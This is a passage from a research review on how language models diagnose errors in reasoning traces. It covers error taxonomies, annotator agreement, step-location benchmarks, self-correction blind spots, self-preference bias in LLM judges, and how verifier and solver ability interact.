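*Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents the Misattribution Framework, which is meant for answers to any kind of request. The researchers drew on failures in real online conversations and on earlier classifications to define 6 main categories, such as instruction following, knowledge and reasoning, divided into 15 secondary ones. Three annotators labelled each of 21,702 answers from two Chinese chatbots, and a senior expert reviewed the labels. Annotators gave each faulty answer only its most relevant category, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out errors that occur together.

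Fleiss' kappa for the categories was 0.832, which is high. However, about 63% of the answers were fully correct and received an empty label. If the calculation included them, part of the agreement was about whether there was an error, which is easier to judge than the kind of error.

The pens answer shows how much the annotators had to settle by convention. It could be labeled a "Result Error" (a wrong outcome, particularly in mathematics or coding), an "Incorrect Answer" (one that doesn't match the right answer to an objective question), or a "Process Error" (a logical flaw in the reasoning). Training can teach annotators to prefer the same label in such cases, but their agreement doesn't make that label the best explanation.

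In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) built a narrower and more detailed scheme. They classified 583 incorrect solutions by Llama 3.3 70B to problems from the MATH test set, working by hand because models still classify errors poorly on hard problems. They took broad categories from earlier studies and grouped similar errors within each to get 21 classes. The most common class, with 77 cases, was applying a theorem that didn't fit, for instance because its conditions didn't hold. The next most common were misreading a figure, table or graph (69) and numerical miscalculation (61).

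"Inappropriate Processing", in which the model introduces an unsuitable operation such as rounding, is one of the rarest classes, with 5 cases. It describes step 2 of the pens trace almost exactly, except that the prompt required the rounding. A diagnosing model that chose this class would identify the correct operation but wrongly attribute it to the solver.

Yoshida and colleagues let a solution belong to several classes and do not report how well annotators agreed, so it is hard to know whether other people would classify the same errors the same way.

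Overall agreement can also hide large differences between categories. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labeled 50 runs by research agents. They agreed more readily about failures with visible evidence, such as a code file that contradicts the report, than about how well an agent had reflected on its own work.

Agreement between model judges can vary greatly with the kind of error. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) used six categories, one of them for sound reasoning. On 300 outputs, two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.906. All 21 disagreements were about whether a correct answer showed enough of its reasoning, and the annotators agreed perfectly on the four kinds of wrong answer. On 600 other outputs, two model judges agreed 71.3% of the time overall, but on only 38.8% of "Premise Hijacking" cases and none of the 36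 "Confidence Snowballing" cases.

These two categories have similar definitions. In Premise Hijacking, the solver accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it. In Confidence Snowballing, one early error spreads through reasoning that is otherwise correct. The pens trace could fit either category, depending on whether the reader attributes the error to the rule or to the solver. People can evidently learn to make such distinctions, but giving two models the same definitions doesn't guarantee that they will classify an error the same way.

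### Naming the type and finding the step

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the early reference point, separated four tasks: detecting that a solution contains an error, finding the first wrong step, naming the type of error, and correcting the solution. It defined nine types of error, including calculation errors, unit conversion errors and missing steps. GPT-4 rewrote correct solutions so that each contained one error of a chosen type. This produced 1,800 faulty solutions, with 100 of each type from each of two collections of word problems, GSM8K and MathQA.

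The table gives the percentage of faulty solutions for which each model named the right step or type.

| Model | GSM8K: step | GSM8K: type | MathQA: step | MathQA: type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3 | 51.6 | 71.4 | 48.1 |
| GLM-4 | 64.0 | 34.9 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Guessing among nine equally common error types would be right 11% of the time, so GPT-4 was using information in the text. It usually found the step containing the error, but it named the wrong type about half the time. A good score for locating errors is therefore weak evidence that the accompanying explanation is right.

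Planted errors are useful because their intended type is known. But three evaluators checked a sample of 180 cases and found that 92.5% met the requirements, so some of the labels are wrong. GPT-4 may also have been better at recognising types of error that it had written itself.

Planted errors can leave traces in the wording, too. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied agent runs in which other researchers had planted mistakes. In two agent systems, a simple classifier that could read only one step's reasoning at a time picked out 95–100% of the faulty steps. Such traces are mostly a problem for models trained on this kind of data. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, which had no such training, hardly changed when Xu and Gao had the faulty step reworded.

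The Misattribution Framework's test used natural errors and gave the models a reference answer. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.885 at detecting errors and 72.4% at naming the category. A model with only 7 billion parameters that Xu and colleagues trained on their annotators' labels reached 0.970 and 83.6%. These scores are for whole answers, so they don't show whether a model could find the step containing the error. Both experiments used the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

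### Which types models confuse

Li and colleagues counted how GPT-3.5 labelled the GSM8K errors under several prompts. The model used the label "calculation error" 890 times, 119 of them correctly. It wrongly applied that label to 132 missing steps and to 145 operator errors, such as adding instead of multiplying. It identified only 4 missing steps correctly but did much better with hallucinations, where a solution adds an invented statement, identifying 358 of 509.

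"Calculation error" was thus a default label, which helps explain an odd result across the six general models in the study. They found the faulty step least often when it contained a calculation error (20%, against an average of 34%), yet they named that type correctly more often than average (31% against 22%). A model that labels almost every error a calculation error will usually label actual calculation errors correctly.

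The order of the error types in the list also mattered. Hallucination came last in the original list, and models recognised it much more often when the researchers reversed the order. GPT-3.5's overall accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21.1% to 28.1% with the reversed list, while GPT-4's changed only from 51.6% to 53.8%. A random order reduced GPT-4's accuracy to 48.3%. Order was only part of the explanation, since models still failed to recognise most missing steps when that type came first. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy to 57.7% and lowered GPT-3.5's to 17.1%.

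Models have similar trouble in law. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) sorted errors in individual steps of answers to US civil procedure questions into misinterpretations, irrelevant premises and factual hallucinations. Agreement among three people who labelled the same 10 answers averaged a kappa of 0.819. But when GPT-4o was asked to match the human labels exactly, it often confused misinterpretations with the other two types.

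They therefore used separate prompts to look for each kind of error, another to check for errors in general, and a final call to GPT-4o to combine the explanations. Human evaluators then compared the results with their own labels for 120 answers by four models. A match counted only if both the category and the explanation agreed. The new system's recall for wrong steps was 84–91%, depending on which model had written the answers, and its specificity was 86–94%.

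The three error categories were very uneven in size. People had used the label "misinterpretation" 115 times out of 131, so a system that gave every wrong step this label would have matched most of theirs. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o could detect and explain errors than that it could tell the three kinds apart. Performance also depended on the model, with specificity on one set of answers falling to about 21% when Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced GPT-4o.

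### Whether the labels help

A correct label helps a model find the error. When Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 which type of error a GSM8K solution contained, its accuracy at finding the wrong step doubled from 14.7% to 29.4%. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.8%. In practice, nobody knows the true label beforehand, so the model must rely on its own.

*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) introduces ETGPO, a method that categorizes a model's errors automatically. The solver attempts a set of practice problems five times. A second model reads the failed traces in batches, looks for the earliest mistake in each, and assigns it to a category, creating new categories as needed. The program discards categories that occur in only one problem and keeps the ten most frequent of the rest. The second model then writes advice about each, with a wrong and a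 correct example, and the program adds the advice to the solver's prompt.

The researchers compared ETGPO with a plain instruction to think step by step and with two established methods for improving prompts, MIPROv2 and GEPA. GPT-4.1 analysed the errors. The table shows average accuracy on six test sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and logic.

| Solver | Plain prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | ETGPO |
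|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.1 | 67.2 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 74.2 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 77.5 |

ETGPO also used about a third as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) as GEPA to prepare the prompt. Its lead over MIPROv2 with DeepSeek is too small to mean much, especially because each method produced only one prompt per dataset.

The categories explain only part of the gain. On the practice problems from two of the datasets, accuracy averaged 62.4% with the plain prompt and 66.6% with ETGPO. When the second model wrote its advice from ten raw failures without sorting them first, accuracy was 65.3%, which preserves about two thirds of the gain. Keeping the categories but shortening the advice to a sentence or two lowered accuracy more, to 64.4%. So detailed advice seems to matter at least as much as the classification.

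Singh and colleagues also report fewer failures in all but one of the six largest categories on each dataset. But the model that invented the categories also sorted the remaining failures, so this is not an independent check of its labels. The method is also limited to adding text to the prompt, so it could not delete the rounding rule from the pens prompt.

Yoshida and colleagues wrote their warning by hand. It lists five checks for each step, such as whether the solver has extracted every condition from the text and verified the requirements of each theorem. These checks cover eight of the 21 classes. In one problem, the owner of at least 200 eggs has one left over when packing them in either twelves or thirteens. Without the warning, Llama 3.3 70B answered 157, which is below the minimum. With the warning, it took the minimum into account and answered 313.

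To see whether the detail mattered, the researchers also tried a bare request to pay attention and a warning about two broad categories of error, logic and understanding the problem. The table shows the average number of wrong answers on 4,300 problems over ten runs.

| Solver | Default prompt | "Pay attention" | Two broad categories | Eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,110.9 | 1,104.8 | 1,102.0 | 1,078.5 |
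| Qwen3-32B | 691.7 | 596.2 | 473.8 | 442.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,058.1 | 2,067.7 | 2,067.0 | 2,021.6 |

The detailed warning worked best for all three models, and the differences were statistically significant. For Llama and Gemma, however, it raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Qwen gained almost six points, but the broad warning also produced 87% of that gain. The test was not fully independent, because the 583 failures used to define the classes came from the same MATH test set as these problems.

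In the legal experiments, Mishra and colleagues added descriptions of the error categories to four kinds of prompt. Llama 3 8B improved with all four, by up to 4 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved with two and got worse with the other two, and the researchers attribute the declines to the model doubting itself.

These gains don't prove that the labels were correct. Advice to check every condition can help a solver whose failures had some other cause, and Yoshida and colleagues did not recount the errors to see which categories had become less common. A stricter test would give the solver equally detailed advice about the wrong categories. If that helped just as much, the benefit would have come from the extra advice rather than the diagnosis.

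## Whether models go easier on their own reasoning

Researchers often describe models as lenient towards their own work, but this can mean several things. A model may build on an error in text it is still writing instead of correcting it. It may approve a finished answer because it would make the same mistake again. It may also judge an answer differently when the prompt says the answer is its own.

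All of these could happen with the pens trace. The solver writes that the total is £4 and goes straight on to the subtraction. When asked to check the answer, it solves the problem again, rounds again, gets £6 again and approves. The label is affecting its verdict if it approves the trace when told it is the author but rejects the same trace when told another model wrote it.

### Errors in text the model is still writing

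A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error in either the model's turn or the user's. In the first condition, the error was at the start of the model's reply, and the model continued from there. In the second, the same text was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the answer provided was 3. The model ended its turn without correcting the answer when it was in its own reply, but explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's message.

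Tsui used three sets of problems. The easiest has 286 trivial questions like this one. The next has 1,313 GSM8K problems whose solutions contain a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1. The hardest has 448 solutions from PRM800K, with mistakes that language models really made. A model's accuracy is the share of problems on which it reached the right final answer despite the error. The "blind spot" compares its accuracy in the two conditions:

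blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 20 of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Dividing by 80 instead of 100 is meant to exclude errors that the model doesn't know how to correct. If a model corrects nothing in the user's message, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

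Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the models' average accuracy, and the last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Problem set | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Model's reply, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
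| GSM8K | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Individual models varied widely around the average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

Adding one word removed most of the gap, so the models usually had the knowledge to correct the error and needed only a prompt to reconsider. Tsui attributes the gap to training data. In five datasets commonly used to train chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

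Models trained to reason at length generally had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 91.6% of the GSM8K errors in its own reply and 88.9% of those in the user's message. One exception was the 8-billion-parameter version, which recovered from 90.6% of trivial errors in the user's message but only 46.2% of those in its own reply. Still, the 64.5% average is a poor guide to models that check their work as they go.

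It is also unclear how much of the blind spot is due to authorship. A model replying to a user's message has a new turn in which to comment on the error, whereas an answer in its own turn may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate this difference from authorship and limits the claim to the model's role in the conversation.

That role has some effect of its own. For two small models, Tsui measured how internal activity differed between the conditions, then shifted it towards the "user's message" state while the error was in the model's reply. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was actually in the user's message. Adding "Wait" hardly shifted the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

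The main test did not use the models' own errors, but a separate check did. Tsui took wrong solutions and factual errors that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had produced and put them in the user's message, as if someone else had written them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they could have caught, although some successes may have been lucky second attempts. In the other cases, the models may have lacked the knowledge to find the error.

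### Wrong answers the model accepts

A model diagnosing errors is usually given a finished trace and asked to check it, so it doesn't have to decide for itself to stop and reconsider. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested how well 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters judge finished solutions. They used nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. Each judging model received a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The solution came from the model itself, from another model in its family (such as a different size of Llama 3), or from a model in a different family.

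The researchers wanted to know how much a solver would improve if it kept producing solutions until the judging model accepted one. With enough attempts, the solver's accuracy approaches the judging model's precision, which here means the share of accepted solutions that are correct. They therefore define

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the judging model accepts 54 of the correct solutions and 18 of the wrong ones. Of the 72 accepted solutions, 75% are correct, a gain of 15 percentage points over the solver's 60%.

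Models gained least from judging their own solutions, slightly more from judging those of other models in their family, and most from judging those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong solutions from themselves and their family, but slightly fewer from other families. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, training for reasoning made models accept more of their own wrong solutions but judge other families' solutions better.

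One explanation is that models accept solutions that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues measured how similar 12 models' solutions to the same problems were by converting the texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of one model's wrong solutions the other accepted, both within and across model families. A model can do this without recognising its own work. In the pens example, a model that would itself round £4.20 to £4 is likely to accept £6 from any solver.

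Another explanation is that some models have already checked their work once. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The errors left in a Qwen3 solution are therefore often ones the model has already missed, so a second check by the same model adds little.

The difference in gains partly reflects how they are measured. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so a strong model can improve its own results much less than those of weaker models. This limit does not explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong solutions, but the difficulty of the problems might. A strong model's few remaining errors are mostly on hard problems, where it would probably judge anyone's solution badly. Lu and colleagues average over all problems, so their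 main comparison cannot rule this out.

They advise choosing a judging model whose solutions differ from the solver's. They also found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic, and less with factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

### Labels that say who wrote the answer

It is hard to isolate the effect of authorship when a model judges ordinary text, because the style may reveal the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by having models judge choices instead of prose. Ten models, most from 2026, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The selections contained none of the models' own writing, but a simple classifier could still identify which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10%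 by chance.

The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a 7-point scale for four qualities, including originality and coherence. At first, they were not told who had made each selection. Seven rated their own selections higher on average, but the difference was significant for only three: Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51). Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated their own significantly lower. The quality of the selections seems to explain much of this, since nearly all the judges rated Kimi's highly.

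The researchers next adjusted for the quality of the selections and for how strict each judge was. Across all ten judges, the adjusted self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost every selection similar ratings. They also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them.

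In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with others that it had rated about equally. They showed the judge one selection at a time, labeled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true source changed it by only 0.02 points.

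The next table shows how each judge's average ratings changed from those it had given without labels.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
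| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges rated selections higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Compared with no label, six judges raised their ratings under "own" and lowered them under "other". For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, only the increase was significant, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its ratings under both labels, which suggests that the presence of any label can affect the score, so the difference between the two labels is firmer evidence than either change alone.

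Chae and colleagues repeated the labelling experiment with 90 research proposals. The ten models had written the proposals, and another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but it lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12 points.

Neither task had right answers, so these results don't show whether a model misses more errors in a proof when the prompt says the model wrote it. Still, leaving the author out of a diagnosis prompt has no downside and removes the possible influence.

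### Separating favouritism from poor judgement

Much of the evidence for self-preference comes from votes, in which a model sees two answers to a question, one of them its own, and picks the better one. A high share of votes for itself proves little, since its answers may really be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtracted the share of votes that the model's answers received from a panel of three other models. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with Llama 3.1 70B's, it voted for its own 52.3% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases, so Qwen was, if anything, slightly hard on itself. (The panel is an imperfect standard. In a separate test, it agreed with human judgements on 74 of 100 comparisons.)

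By this measure, small models appeared far more biased than large ones. Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had a score of 2.1. A reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, also appeared biased, with a score of 4.8.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection. The questions a model gets wrong are hard for it, so it may also be bad at judging anyone's answers to them. Its votes for its own wrong answers might then be ordinary mistakes rather than favoritism.

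Their argument starts by splitting up the votes:

- Acc is the share of questions on which the model's own answer is really the better one.
- LSP, "legitimate self-preference", is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP, "illegitimate self-preference", is the same probability when its own answer is worse.

The overall share of votes for itself is the average of the last two, weighted by how often each case occurs:

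SP = Acc · LSP + (1 − Acc) · ILSP

Bias is the difference between the votes the model gives itself and the votes it deserves, SP − Acc. Since Acc · LSP − Acc equals −Acc · (1 − LSP), this becomes

Bias = (1 − Acc) · ILSP − Acc · (1 − LSP)

The first product counts undeserved votes for itself. The second counts deserved votes that it failed to give. Suppose that Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9. Then

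Bias = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

The model votes for itself 70% of the time but deserves only 60%.

This score is not clear evidence of favouritism, because a judge that tosses a coin can score higher. For a coin, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5. If the judge's own answers are better on only 30% of questions, its bias is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, even though a coin cannot favour anyone. This may be why the smallest models did so badly in Chen and colleagues' test. Their answers were rarely the better ones, so random votes would have picked them far more often than they deserved.

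To separate the two explanations, Roytburg and colleagues take the questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replace that answer with one from another model that was also worse. The question and the better answer stay the same. The judge votes again, and the researchers subtract its new probability of choosing the worse answer from the old one. In the example above, ILSP is 0.4. If the judge also votes for the other model's worse answers with probability 0.35, only 0.05 of the ILSP is specific to its own answers.

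The researchers applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including the data from Chen and colleagues. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset they report, all with models from 2025 or earlier, 28 (52%) still showed statistically significant self-preference. The paper's abstract gives 51%.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of its other main figure, 89.6%. According to the abstract, the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of the total self-preference. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the 89.6% to the judge's uncertainty, leaving 10.4% as possible favouritism. The detailed results support the second account, because the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6% across 50 of the combinations. That average leaves out four combinations that involve news summaries, and including them raises it to about 93%.

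The low average understates how strongly some judges favor their own answers, because it includes others that voted for other models' inferior answers more often than for their own. In the 28 combinations that remained significant, judges were on average about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for their own inferior answer than for another model's. For Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the difference was 23 points.

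The control also changes which models look biased. The next table shows how Qwen2.5 models of different sizes judge answers to general requests, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent.

| Size of Qwen2.5 judge (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
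| 7 billion | 35.8% | +3.3 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model voted for its own inferior answers about half the time, but it voted for other models' inferior answers about as often. The largest model made this mistake much less often, but more than half of the mistakes it did make were specific to its own answers. Using a larger model may therefore reduce bad votes without removing the favouritism. Asking the judges to reason before voting did not reliably help, and in some cases it increased the Qwen models' self-preference.

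The control works only if the substitute answer is about as convincing as the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and separately by excluding models from the judge's family. The results were similar, although the first test was less precise.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used another control, which allows for a model being too hard on itself. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with about equally good ones, whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a 10-point scale. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither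 was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. The paired answers may not have been as equal as intended, since the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. But the results vary enough that it is unsafe to assume a model will be lenient with itself, as it could also be too harsh.

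### From votes to steps

These votes only partly resemble step-level diagnosis. A judge has to choose one of two answers even when it sees no difference, whereas a diagnosing model usually reads a single trace and can report no error. Finding the first wrong step also takes more than knowing which answer is better. So a 10-point excess of votes for a model's own answers does not mean its recall will be 10 points lower on its own traces.

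Lu and colleagues collected verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", which are closer to diagnosis because a model that accepts a wrong solution has missed an error. But these verdicts don't show whether the model would have found the step containing the error. Samanta and colleagues asked models to locate errors in their own traces, but not in comparable traces by other models.

The method of Roytburg and colleagues would carry over more easily than their percentages. A researcher could collect problems that two models both got wrong, and ask one of them to find the first wrong step in each model's trace. If the errors were about equally hard to find, the difference in exact-step accuracy would show whether the model does worse on its own errors. The test would also need correct traces from both models to measure false alarms. A model that is less ready to flag errors in its own work would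 miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms, while a model that is worse at detecting its own errors might raise false alarms at the same rate on both sets. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the earlier conversation makes a model more likely to defend its work, starting a new one is a simple remedy. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors, such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or an important omission, were then planted in each piece, for a total of 150.

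The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions: once in the original session, twice in that session with the first review still visible, in a new session containing only the work, and in a new session containing the work and the original prompt. Song included the second review in the original session to check whether any improvement came from a fresh session or just from looking again. Song planned three runs of each condition.

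The F1 score in the table is the standard one, not the ProcessBench version. Precision here is the share of reported errors that matched a planted error.

| Type of review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

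Reviewing in a new session was significantly better than reviewing a second time in the original one (p = 0.004). It was not significantly better than a single review in the original session (p = 0.26), which found slightly more of the planted errors. The comparison with the new session that included the prompt was also inconclusive (p = 0.057).

The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, that the new session beat all three alternatives. But Song had tested significance only on the first run, in which the new session scored 37.2% and a single review in the original session scored 25.7%. In the second run, the new session scored lower than the single review, 25.0% against 28.6%. In the third run of single reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song later excluded that run because there was no way to confirm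 that the model had produced the descriptions. With that run included, all three comparisons would have been significant, so the stronger claim depends on the excluded data.

Language could also have changed the ranking. The work and the reviews in the original session were in Korean, but the reviews in new sessions were in English. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

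The experiment suggests that anyone who wants a second review from the same model should probably ask for it in a new session. It is uncertain whether this also helps with the model's natural errors, because Song counted only planted errors. A new session removes the earlier conversation but doesn't change the model's knowledge or habits, so the model may well make the same mistake when it checks the work.

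It can also remove information that a diagnosis needs, such as the rounding rule in the pens prompt.

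## How the diagnosing model's ability and the trace's length matter

A model that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell whether a solution is right, so a more capable model should be better at checking. In self-diagnosis, however, the same model also writes the trace, so using a more capable model also changes the errors there are to find. It makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder to see. If the pens trace contained the line 10 − 4 = 7, almost any checker would notice. The rounding in step 2 is less obvious because the later steps are consistent with it.

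### Varying the solver and the diagnosing model separately

To separate these effects, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models in every pairing of solver and diagnosing model. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, academic knowledge and logical reasoning, and the researchers measured its ability by its share of right answers. The models then judged a sample of one another's solutions as correct or incorrect as a whole, not step by step.

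The solver's ability had a large effect on recall. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so harder problems don't explain the difference. Part of it may arise because models tend to accept more wrong solutions from their own family, but recall fell as solvers got stronger for nearly all the diagnosing models. Specificity changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest solvers.

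Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in recall to the kinds of errors strong solvers make. They had GPT-4.1 mini search the incorrect solutions for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers, and it found fewer of these in stronger solvers' work. A strong solver was more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently. Two models that reason at length, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, also caught fewer errors by strong solvers.

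The diagnosing model's ability to solve problems also affected how well it judged others' solutions, but how much depended on the problems' difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, the average of recall and specificity rose steadily with the model's ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off. In one group of such problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both scored around 70% as judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could each solve nearly all of the easiest problems, but their scores as judges differed by about 10 points.

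Ability matters partly because models often check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the cases in which GPT-4o rejected a correct solution involved a mistake in its own solving. With multiple-choice questions, this method can produce results worse than guessing. Suppose there are three options and the diagnosing model always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct solution, so its specificity is 0%. When the solver is also wrong, the two models will pick different wrong options about half the time, so recall is about 50%. The average of specificity and recall is therefore about 25%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

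A better checker doesn't always make up for errors that are harder to detect. When the solver was strong, filtering out wrong solutions with GPT-4o instead of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B made little difference, and neither raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. These results don't show what happens when solver and checker improve together, as they do in self-diagnosis, though in Samanta and colleagues' experiment, larger models located errors in their own traces more precisely than smaller ones.

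### What more computation buys

A developer can have the same model do more checking instead of switching to a stronger one. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares four ways to check solutions on ProcessBench. In the simplest, the model reads the whole solution once and names the first wrong step. The second repeats this eight times and takes the most common answer. The third makes a separate call for each step, showing the model only the problem, the steps so far and the step to be judged, and takes the earliest step the model rejects as the answer. The fourth also judges each step separately, but takes eight votes on every step.

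ProcessBench solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so reading a whole solution eight times takes about as many calls as checking each step once. Eight votes on every step take about 60 calls per solution. The table gives average ProcessBench scores. The first three models were trained to reason at length, and the fourth was not.

| Model | One reading | Eight readings | One call per step | Eight votes per step |
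|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.0 | – | 60.0 | – |

With about the same amount of computation, judging each step separately worked better than rereading the whole solution. The smallest model gained the most, but even with 60 calls per solution it scored slightly lower than the 32-billion-parameter version did with a single reading. All of these scores are below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached with one reading in 2024. Extra computation can therefore make up for some lack of ability, but using a better model may require less computation overall.

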